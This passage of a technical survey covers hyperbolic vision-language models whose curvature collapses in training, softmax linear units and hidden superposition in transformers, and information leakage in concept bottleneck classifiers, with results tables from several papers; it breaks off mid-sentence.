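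Kim and colleagues also tried to use the order as a person might, by starting at a specific concept, moving towards the centre, and recording the nearest concept at each step. When they offered only the concept's true ancestors as candidates, four models got the order partly right. With the whole hierarchy as candidates, none reached the level they had set in advance for a usable hierarchy. At the worst step, a single wrong concept made up 87% to 99% of the answers.

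Distances between classes follow WordNet more closely in hyperbolic models than in CLIP, with a correlation of 0.49 for base-size MERU against 0.37 for CLIP. But nearly all of this correlation comes from the vectors' directions. Adding the difference in length to the prediction explained at most another 0.3% of the variation. The highest correlation, 0.51, came from the retrained HyCoCLIP, which had almost no curvature left. The angle between two vectors can show that "dog" and "animal" are related, but it can't show which concept includes the other because it is the same measured from either vector.

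### The low-curvature shortcut

Kim and colleagues found that the entailment loss makes this problem worse, although it is the part of the design meant to impose order and should have prevented it. This happens because c is in the denominator of the cone formula, so lowering the curvature widens every cone at once.

Take a caption at radius 0.5 whose matching image lies 60 degrees off the cone's axis, and keep both fixed while c falls.

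| c | √c × radius | Half-aperture | Amount by which the image violates the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 24° | 36° |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 34° | 26° |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 53° | 7° |
| 0.16 | 0.20 | 90° | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 90° | 0° |

Lowering c from 1 to 0.1 widens the cone to cover half the space and removes the penalty, even though the caption and image haven't moved. The network can therefore satisfy the loss by changing one number instead of learning thousands of relations between concepts.

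A cone is fully open, or *saturated*, whenever u is 0.2 or less. In that range, the space is also within 0.7% of flat. The caption cones were saturated in all three designs, so a low violation rate here is only weak evidence of a well-learned hierarchy. Saturated cones still exclude some images, though, and in most of the comparisons, images fell inside their own caption's cone far more often than inside a random caption's. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary similarity in direction could produce the same result.

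To check whether training takes the shortcut, they recorded how strongly each loss pushed on the curvature during six training runs. While c was falling to its floor, the entailment loss pushed it down at every step. Its typical push was 48 to 701 times as strong as the contrastive loss's, or 10 to 140 times after accounting for the smaller weight the designers give the entailment loss.

Even without the entailment loss, c reached the floor, after about 10,000 steps instead of about 7,400. The embeddings were in a properly curved region early in these runs, with u peaking at around 1.6 to 1.7. But u dropped to about 0.34 by step 11,000, and to about 0.10 in two runs that Kim and colleagues continued to step 40,000. Weight decay, a routine part of training that keeps weights small, may have partly caused the vectors to shrink, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the loss.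 EuCLIP, a 2024 study by Chou and Alam, had already found hyperbolic models that ended at the curvature floor without an entailment loss, and flat versions of CLIP that matched or beat them.

So the shortcut speeds up a collapse that would happen anyway. The simplest explanation is that the contrastive loss doesn't require the curvature. Matching captions with photographs works well enough in flat space, so training doesn't keep the network in the curved region.

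*ARGENT* (Huynh, Souri and colleagues, 2026) independently identified a related weakness. The cone's width depends on √c times the vector's length, so a network can also widen the cone by shortening the caption vector. *ARGENT* removes the aperture from the loss, penalizes the angle directly, and adds a term that keeps the vectors from becoming too short or too long. Kim and colleagues couldn't test *ARGENT* because its weights and code were unavailable.

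### Deleting the map

For *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) reimplemented ARGENT and trained it alongside MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. In the small-encoder models whose curvature they plot, the curvature c fell to its floor of 0.1 within the first tenth of training. This happened in ARGENT too, so closing the shortcut in the cone was not enough to prevent it. All 64 of PHyCLIP's curvatures did the same, even though weight decay in that model pulls them back towards 1.

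They then removed the exponential map from the finished models and measured flat distances instead (the ablation). They also retrained each design from scratch without curvature (the matched controls). In the table, S and B are the small and base image encoders, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | Classification, with map | Classification, map deleted | Retrieval, with map | Retrieval, map deleted | ImageNet, hyperbolic | ImageNet, flat control |
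|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU-S | 19.66 | 19.67 | 44.81 | 44.83 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| MERU-B | 22.22 | 22.23 | 49.20 | 49.24 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| HyCoCLIP-S | 23.80 | 23.78 | 50.09 | 50.11 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| HyCoCLIP-B | 25.02 | 25.01 | 52.47 | 52.54 | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| ARGENT-S | 22.99 | 22.95 | 48.34 | 48.24 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| ARGENT-B | 24.35 | 24.32 | 52.57 | 52.56 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| PHyCLIP-S | 23.03 | 23.01 | 49.34 | 49.24 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
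| PHyCLIP-B | 25.06 | 24.97 | 52.35 | 52.58 | 20.1 | 20.5 |

Deleting the map never changed an average by more than 0.23 percentage points, but a strongly curved model could also show so small a change. Both tasks only rank candidates by distance, and if all the candidates are equally far from the centre, curved and flat distances give the same ranking at any curvature. The images in these models are almost equally far from the centre. In the released base-size MERU, for instance, Kim and colleagues measured a median u of 0.264, and 99% of images were below 0.273.

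The flat controls don't have that weakness, because they were trained without curvature. They did better on average classification in six of the eight comparisons and on average retrieval in seven. On measures of how far a wrong answer is from the right one in the WordNet tree, they did better in 30 comparisons, did worse in nine and tied in one. They also ended up with nearly the same distances from the centre for images and captions, so flat space is enough for the losses to produce whatever order those distances contain.

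Byrman and colleagues don't conclude that flat models are better, and their experiment couldn't show it. They trained on about 3 million image-caption pairs, a quarter of what MERU's designers used and less than 1% of the 400 million used for the original CLIP. They also trained each model only once, so some differences may be chance. The clearest exception to the pattern is the small HyCoCLIP, whose flat control did worse on all eight retrieval measures, by 1.8 to 5.7 percentage points, though a second run might not reproduce this gap.

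To check this at larger scale, they deleted the map from the released MERU and HyCoCLIP models. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 37.5% for MERU and 45.8% for HyCoCLIP. This repeats the weaker of the two experiments. Nobody has yet trained the flat controls at that scale, although Kim and colleagues' measurements of u in the same released models support the same conclusion.

### What the audits leave open

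The results are good evidence that curvature does not survive training in these four designs. The evidence about hierarchy is less complete, and Kim and colleagues say they haven't shown that hierarchy is absent. Their main test of radial order misses small effects, and some small effects turned up elsewhere. They also don't claim to know why HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP settle so close to u = 0.2, where cones saturate. To find out, someone would have to change K, which would move that boundary, and check whether the models settle near the new one.

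Neither group thinks hyperbolic geometry is the wrong tool. Byrman and colleagues expect better optimization to make it useful, but they predict that training the current designs longer or on more data would only prolong the nearly flat phase. This is plausible given how early the collapse happens, but they haven't tested it.

*Accept the Modality Gap* (Ramasinghe, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the curvature doesn't collapse. It uses an angle-based loss that doesn't force images and captions to lie close together. With this loss, the learned curvature rose during training, while MERU's fell until it hit the clamp. In a test of whether the model places pictures of car parts under the correct parent categories, with both curvatures fixed at 0.1, the new loss scored 94.6% at the first level of the hierarchy, against 21.1% for MERU.

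The same experiment gives little evidence that curvature caused the improvement. When Ramasinghe and colleagues fixed the curvature at higher values, the car-parts score was 93.3% at 0.5, 83.7% at 1 and 88.8% at 3. On a second dataset, the score was 67.9% at a curvature of 0.1 and 68.2% at 3. The new loss clearly helped, and it helped just as much in the flattest space they tried. A rising c also doesn't guarantee a rising u, because the vectors may shrink at the same time.

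Sinha and colleagues instead give the network a known hierarchy, adding one penalty that makes distances between classes match it and another that keeps its root near the centre. The network then does not have to discover the hierarchy, but someone has to write it down first, which is much harder for the open-ended content of web captions than for 100 labelled classes.

### Language models

The best case for hyperbolic geometry at larger scale comes from text. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even ordinary Euclidean models arrange their tokens in a somewhat tree-like structure, with frequent, abstract words near the centre and rare, specific ones further out. The survey presents this as support for hyperbolic designs, but it could equally suggest that models do not need them, since Euclidean models already learn this structure.

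He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, built language models that are hyperbolic throughout, including attention, normalization and the residual stream, rather than only in a map added at the end. In the mixture-of-experts version, HELM-MiCE, each expert has its own curvature, starting between −0.1 and −2. They trained hyperbolic and flat models of the same sizes, up to a billion parameters, on the same set of about 5 billion Wikipedia tokens. The accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks.

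| Model | Parameters | Geometry | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA design | 115 million | Flat | 23.3% |
| HELM-D | 115 million | Hyperbolic | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 design | 120 million | Flat | 22.8% |
| HELM-MiCE, all curvatures fixed at −1 | 120 million | Hyperbolic | 23.7% |
| HELM-MiCE | 120 million | Hyperbolic | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 design | 1 billion | Flat | 23.9% |
| HELM-MiCE | 1 billion | Hyperbolic | 24.9% |

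The hyperbolic models score higher in every comparison, including the one with fixed curvature, where training could not flatten the space by lowering c. But one of the benchmarks offers five answers per question and the others generally offer four, so random guessing would average about 24%. Four of the seven models score below that, and the best is less than a percentage point above it. Such small differences between models that have barely learned to answer the questions are weak evidence for any architecture. He and colleagues also write that the fixed-curvature model beats the flat one on all five benchmarks, but their table shows it behind on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 23.5% against 24.2%.

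Nobody seems to have published a measurement of u for HELM. Neither audit covers language models, and He and colleagues base their case on accuracy. Fixing the curvature at −1 doesn't determine u, because it fixes c but not the radius.

The answer for HELM may differ from the one for MERU, because HELM's normalization layers rescale the main part of each token's vector to a root mean square of 1 before applying learned scaling factors. A vector with 256 entries would then have a length of 16, and with c = 1 its u would also be 16, far into the curved region, unless training made the scaling factors very small. However, the same step gives all tokens nearly the same radius, so at those points in the network a general word could not lie much closer to the centre than a specific one, even if the space around them were strongly curved.

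## Softmax linear units: an activation function meant to give each neuron one meaning

Normalization layers also affected the results with the *softmax linear unit* (SoLU), an activation function that does the same job in a neuron as ReLU. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced the usual activation function in transformers' MLP layers with SoLU, hoping that more neurons would each respond to one recognizable thing. Human raters could interpret more of the neurons, and the models predicted text as well as ordinary ones. But the researchers also found signs that other features had moved into weak activations, which the raters hadn't looked at.

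### Why SoLU favours one neuron per feature

The ordinary models used an activation function called GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid works as a gate between 0 and 1, and it depends only on the neuron's own input. SoLU replaces it with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The gates now add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input closes the gates of the others.

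| Input to four neurons | Output of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

The first and last inputs both add up to 4. SoLU keeps 3.79 of that total when one neuron holds all of it and only 1 when four neurons share it.

SoLU also penalizes a neuron that represents two features. Suppose each feature adds 2 to the neuron's input while the other three neurons stay at 0. One feature alone gives an output of 1.42, but both together give 3.79, about 2.7 times as much. Later layers that rely on the two contributions adding linearly will get the wrong amount.

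The network has to apply SoLU, but SoLU only encourages it to represent one feature per neuron. The network can still spread a feature over many neurons, although this weakens the signal.

### The cost, and the LayerNorm that removed it

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Superposition would explain this, since a network that can't pack extra features into its neurons represents fewer features.

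Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, thinking it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and the penalty disappeared. They trained pairs of models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at the trivia questions in TriviaQA.

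### What the raters saw

To compare readability at five model sizes, the researchers drew 60 neurons at random from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart. For each neuron, a rater who was one of the authors saw about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The rater had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

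| Model size | Readable neurons, ordinary model | Readable neurons, SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

The neurons the researchers could now interpret included one for text encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits) and one for numbers that count people. SoLU helped most in the early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models.

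At 64 layers, 25 of 60 neurons were interpretable in the softmax linear unit model, against 20 in the ordinary model, a difference that chance could easily produce. The small sample also makes it hard to tell how sharply the benefit falls as models grow. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent subtler concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize. But if that were the whole explanation, the ordinary model's share of interpretable neurons should have fallen too, and it stayed about the same.

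"Softmax Linear Units" also reports ratings of 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model's interpretability was about halfway between that of the standard model and the SoLU model, so SoLU was responsible for only part of the improvement.

### How LayerNorm brings hidden features back

Take a feature that the network spreads over four neurons as the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1).

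1. SoLU turns it into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Someone reading the neurons at this point sees four weak activations.
2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 0.19, which leaves (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25).
3. It then divides by the standard deviation, 0.25, and returns (1, −1, 1, −1).

The original pattern is back at full strength, and the later layers receive it as strongly as (4, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the mean turns a perfectly even pattern such as (1, 1, 1, 1) into all zeros, but the network can use any number of uneven patterns.

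A strong single-neuron feature can still mask the spread-out one. When both are present, the input is (5, −1, 1, −1), and after SoLU and LayerNorm it becomes about (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). The gap between the third neuron and its neighbours shrinks from 2 to 0.01. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed that SoLU models have two tiers of features, where those aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are active, and the spread-out ones have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present.

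The algebra also implies something odd about the competition between neurons. On any given token, the softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the values share:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

So the division that makes the gates compete has no effect on what the model computes. It changes only the values that researchers read between the two operations, and the raters' examples came from those values. The exponential does affect the computation because it enlarges strong activations relative to weak ones, which may be why some features were still represented by single neurons.

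To look for direct evidence of hidden features, the researchers compared a neuron's activations before and after LayerNorm across their whole range, not just the strongest ones. One of them took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weaker activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. He did the sorting informally and knew which examples were which, though the researchers thought the effect too striking to be an artefact. The comparison covers only one neuron, and it doesn't show that the model needs those weak activations, which an ablation would test.

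### Is interpretability free?

Elhage and colleagues saw both benefits and drawbacks in SoLU but considered it an improvement overall. It let them understand many more features than before without reducing performance, which suggested to them that designers might find other architectures that are just as capable and much easier to understand.

Critics argued that if superposition lowers an ordinary network's loss, then a softmax linear unit network that matches its loss with the same number of neurons probably still uses superposition somewhere. Some considered a network that only looks readable more dangerous than one that plainly isn't, because an overseer would stop searching too early. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes a tradeoff in which more neurons have one meaning but others become less interpretable.

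The critics have the better case on SoLU. The loss in performance disappeared when LayerNorm gave features spread across many neurons a way around SoLU, although LayerNorm may also have helped by making training easier. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of readability. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly, and this becomes a poor guide once designers optimize for it.

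Neurons in ordinary models have the same weakness. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested a layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, against a transcoder. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the layer with sparse features. The layer's neurons were about as readable as the transcoder's features when judged by the examples that activated them most strongly. When the examples came from the whole range of activation, the neurons did noticeably worse.

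A model can score higher on readability because it trained poorly. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a model with the 12-layer GPT-2 small design, and three trained poorly. On a measure of how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that drive it, the five good copies scored 34 to 38 and the three bad ones scored 41 to 49. Readability comparisons therefore need models of equal quality, which Elhage and colleagues took care to provide.

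Oskin also tried other activation functions. Sigmoid and softplus, whose output always rises with their input, made it much easier to tell what drives a unit. But the output of such a unit never reaches zero, so anyone who adds a new association to it needs a second edit to stop the association from appearing everywhere. ReLU also made units easier to read, but it reduced accuracy.

### Sparsity without SoLU

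Anthropic gave up on designing language models whose neurons each have one meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since a feature can't be spread over several neurons, but the neurons still mixed unrelated features.

They explain why using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token.

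- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A or B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable" than they had thought, and turned to sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reported that randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons.

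The example depends on having fewer neurons than features. With one neuron for each of the four features, the loss would be zero, so combining features could not reduce it. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses far more neurons and a stricter rule than SoLU's. Each MLP layer keeps only its eight largest activations and sets the rest to exactly zero, so a later normalization cannot enlarge them.

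They trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The table gives the average accuracy for 100 neurons; random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Score |
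|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the sparsity. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of the ordinary one. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one, each neuron in the ordinary MLP mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

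This doesn't refute Bricken and colleagues, who argued against language models whose neurons all have one meaning. A score of 0.866 falls short of that, and children's stories contain far fewer features than the text a frontier model learns from. But the result does suggest that designers can make neurons easier to interpret by increasing width. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight while keeping the same loss requires only about 2.3 times the width, though every model behind that estimate was small and trained with the same random seed.

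*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes another kind of tradeoff. Its readable units compute logical combinations such as "A and not B", but the design keeps a fraction of ordinary GELU units because the model trains better with them. Computation can bypass the readable units by going through the GELU units. Barez and colleagues conclude from SoLU that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place. They take this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse.

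### SoLU in small vision networks

Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) used SoLU as a diagnostic tool in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*. They wanted to know why some image classifiers work poorly below 1.5 million parameters, and suspected that these networks rely on interference between overlapping features. Each network consists of bottlenecks, blocks that widen or narrow the number of channels and then restore it. They added SoLU and a LayerNorm at the end of every block, retrained the networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the loss of accuracy. Inside the blocks, they also switched the normalization between LayerNorm and Batch Norm, which rescales each channel using a whole batch of images.

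| Block design | Drop with Batch Norm | Drop with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted (MobileNetV2 and V3) | nearly 50% | 17% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | 6% | about 1% |

They infer that the designs with large drops depend on interference and the others hardly use it. The drops are large enough to show that designs differ greatly in how well they tolerate SoLU. The interference explanation is less certain, because the inserted module includes the same LayerNorm that can restore spread-out features in a transformer. A version with the added LayerNorm but no SoLU would have helped separate the two effects, but they don't report one.

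Their measurements of overlap also fit the explanation poorly. In the original MobileNetV3, most channels were close to perpendicular, whereas heavy interference should show up as overlap. The channels overlapped more after training with SoLU, although SoLU was designed to reduce overlap. Hollard and colleagues were looking for accuracy in small networks and didn't test whether people could interpret the neurons.

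### Where SoLU stands now

SoLU survives mostly in small research models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls SoLU transformers uncommon. It describes a 2023 method that graphs the token sequences that activate each neuron. According to the review, the method works only on SoLU models and fails for more complex neurons in later layers.

The need for a special activation function has also become less obvious. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B for choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and the circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, though, and neurons in a small circuit can still have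 other meanings in other contexts.

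## Concept bottlenecks in classifiers and the problem of leakage

Training determines what each neuron in a SoLU model responds to, whereas a *concept bottleneck model* assigns meanings to units in advance. People label the training data with concepts, each unit in one layer learns one of them, and the model predicts its answer from those units alone. A person can then see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that the model got wrong. But the units often carry information beyond their assigned concepts, and researchers disagree about whether this is always a fault.

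### Two stages and two losses

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its standard form. One network, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores, and a second network, f, turns the scores into a label:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The wiring is a hard constraint, since nothing reaches the label except through the scores. What the scores mean is only a soft bias. It comes from a *concept loss*, which measures how far the scores are from people's concept labels. A separate *task loss* measures how far the final answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two:

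- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two networks meet only after training, when f receives g's scores for the first time.
- **Sequential:** g learns the concepts first and then stays fixed, and f learns from g's scores.
- **Joint:** both networks train together to lower task loss + λ · concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

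"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the design on two image datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The second has 36,369 knee x-rays, which radiologists had graded for arthritis and labelled with ten clinical signs. For the birds, the network g that predicted the attributes from the photographs was Inception-v3, which has roughly 25 million parameters.

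| Training | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes | X-rays: typical error in the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network has no attribute units, so its 9.3% comes from a linear readout of its neurons. The bottleneck therefore made the attributes easier to read. It also lowered accuracy on the birds, but joint training recovered most of that loss. Koh and colleagues attribute the recovery to the joint model's freedom to adjust its concepts to the task. That freedom also allows leakage.

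### How a score leaks

Suppose two bird species have identical labels for every concept. Both have wings, and the "has wings" unit gives 0.51 for the first species and 0.58 for the second. A reader would take both scores as "yes". But f can tell the species apart every time with a threshold at 0.545.

Joint training favours this arrangement. If the two species are equally common, a classifier with only the true concepts has to guess, for a task loss of ln 2 = 0.69. With the two scores, the task loss can fall almost to zero. The concept loss for a "yes" is the negative logarithm of the score, which averages 0.61 here. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the birds, so the leak would add about 0.006 to the total loss. A larger λ would discourage such low scores but would not prevent leakage, because scores of 0.95 and 0.99 separate the species just as well and have an average concept loss of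 0.03.

The unit still detects wings perfectly, but training has repurposed it, like the "dog" unit that also signalled grass.

### The first experiments

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined trained bottlenecks with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that the maps for individual concepts also covered irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background. Margeloiu's group attributed this to joint training and suggested training the concept predictor without the task.

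In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that a concept network can leak information even if it is trained first and then frozen. They removed every 4 and 5 from the MNIST handwritten digits and trained a small network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true concepts are useless for this task, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

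This happens because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The first network carried this information even though no loss had rewarded it for doing so.

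Mahinpei and colleagues also built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least two of the concepts are yes. They trained a model jointly but gave it labels for only two of the concepts. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The true values of the two labelled concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two units also encoded the missing concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit didn't help, because the model didn't reliably encode the missing concept there. In a separate digit task, removing the correlations between units didn't prevent leakage either, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

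In 2022, Havasi and colleagues responded to leakage with a model that passes only binary concept values to the classifier. It predicts the concepts one at a time, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. They also proposed a *side channel*, a set of unnamed units that carry information missing from the concept list. Later researchers have tested both ideas.

### Two ways to measure it

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as surplus accuracy:

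Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

One experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts that don't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A classifier given the true concepts classifies 60% of the pictures correctly.

| Design | Accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7% | not applicable |
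| Bottleneck with soft scores | 91.2% | 31.2 points |
| Binary concepts, predicted one after another | 52.3% | 0 |
| Binary concepts, with correlations between them | 57.7% | 0 |
| Soft scores, each class linked only to its own concepts | 57.1% | 0 |

Accuracy well above what the true concepts allow is strong evidence of leakage, but a model without this surplus may still leak. In the usual version of the CUB bird dataset, for example, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, and together these labels identify the species. A classifier given the true concepts can therefore reach 100% accuracy, so no model can show a surplus, however much it leaks.

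The *shuffled-concept test*, which retrains a model on randomly assigned labels as in the "dog" example, doesn't have this limitation. Park (2026) ran it on CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. Two designs with binary concepts scored 1.0%, and a third, which models correlations between its concepts, scored 5.0%. A *label-free* bottleneck, whose concept labels come from CLIP instead of people, scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when trained on the correct labels.

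Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how a model can ignore its concepts so completely. Many recent bottlenecks start from a frozen image network that outputs a vector e. One matrix turns e into concept scores, and another turns the scores into a prediction:

ŷ = W₂(W₁e) = (W₂W₁)e

The two matrices multiply into one, so with enough concepts, the result can match any linear classifier applied directly to e, whatever the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues got over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings such as "yeoxs" as the concepts. They recommend a non-linear layer before the concept scores, which stops the matrices from merging. It can't stop leakage in general, because the network in Mahinpei's digit experiment leaked despite having two non-linear layers.

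### When leakage appears, and what reduces it

Leakage can reduce training loss the most when the concept list is incomplete, but it also occurs with complete lists. When Mahinpei and colleagues supplied labels for all three concepts in their artificial task, each unit predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6, whereas a unit without leakage would score 0.5. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes extra structure in the concept scores even when the answer is simply "concept 1 or concept 2".

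The most direct remedy for leakage is to use binary, or *hard*, concepts. Scores of 0.51 and 0.58 both become 1, so the classifier can't use the difference between them. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much performance this loses depends on the concept list.

| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
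|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Hard bottleneck with a 20-unit side channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

With a full list, hard concepts barely reduce accuracy. With a short one, accuracy is about 17 points lower on the birds and 24 points lower on the animals than with an ordinary network. The ordinary network doesn't use the concepts, so its drop on CUB must come from some other difference in the setup. Concept embeddings, which give each concept a vector instead of one score, avoid most of the loss by carrying extra information. On the birds with 22 concepts, their surplus would still be zero, because their accuracy of 64.8% is below the 84.9% that the true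 concepts allow.

Hard concepts can still leak in principle. Twenty-two yes-or-no units can form about four million patterns, and joint training could use some wrong answers as a code for the species. The concept loss penalizes those wrong answers, which may be why Park's hard models stayed at chance. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured more about the images than they had expected. But they trace the problems they observed to the flexibility of soft scores, and their results suggest that soft concepts leak more than hard ones, although Sinha and Zhang cite the paper as showing the opposite.

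Restricting which concepts each class could depend on also removed the surplus in one test, even though the scores stayed soft. Kalampalikis and colleagues linked each clothing class only to its relevant concepts, so the model couldn't identify a shirt from small changes in the "shoes" score. When they restored the missing links, the surplus returned to 30 points, or to 8 if the scores for mutually exclusive concepts still had to sum to 1. Someone has to specify the right links first, which is easier for ten kinds of clothing than for most tasks.

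*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) changes the loss instead. It adds a term that penalizes errors in predicting each unit's activation from the true concept label alone. Any other information in the activation increases these errors, so training discourages it, though a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty.

Side channels carry the extra information separately rather than reducing it, in the hope that the named units will encode only their own concepts. But the network may learn to rely on the side channel for everything and bypass the named units. To prevent this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switched off the whole channel at random during training. Their model reached 92.4% accuracy on the clothing images, close to that of the ordinary network. But when the channel was switched off too rarely, it remained dominant by their measure of how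 much each route contributes.

### Why a true correction can do harm

The main practical promise of a concept bottleneck is that a person can correct the concepts it predicts. If the model misses a bone spur in an x-ray, a radiologist can set that concept to "yes" and get a new answer.

Leakage can make a correction harm the prediction. In the example of the two species, f classifies any bird with a "has wings" score above 0.545 as the second species. If someone raises the score of a bird of the first species from 0.51 to 1, the model's answer changes from right to wrong. The bird does have wings, but the correction erased the information that the model was using.

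On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of the soft bottleneck fell from 91.2% to about 60% as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected its concepts, which is the level the true concepts allow. Park found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts:

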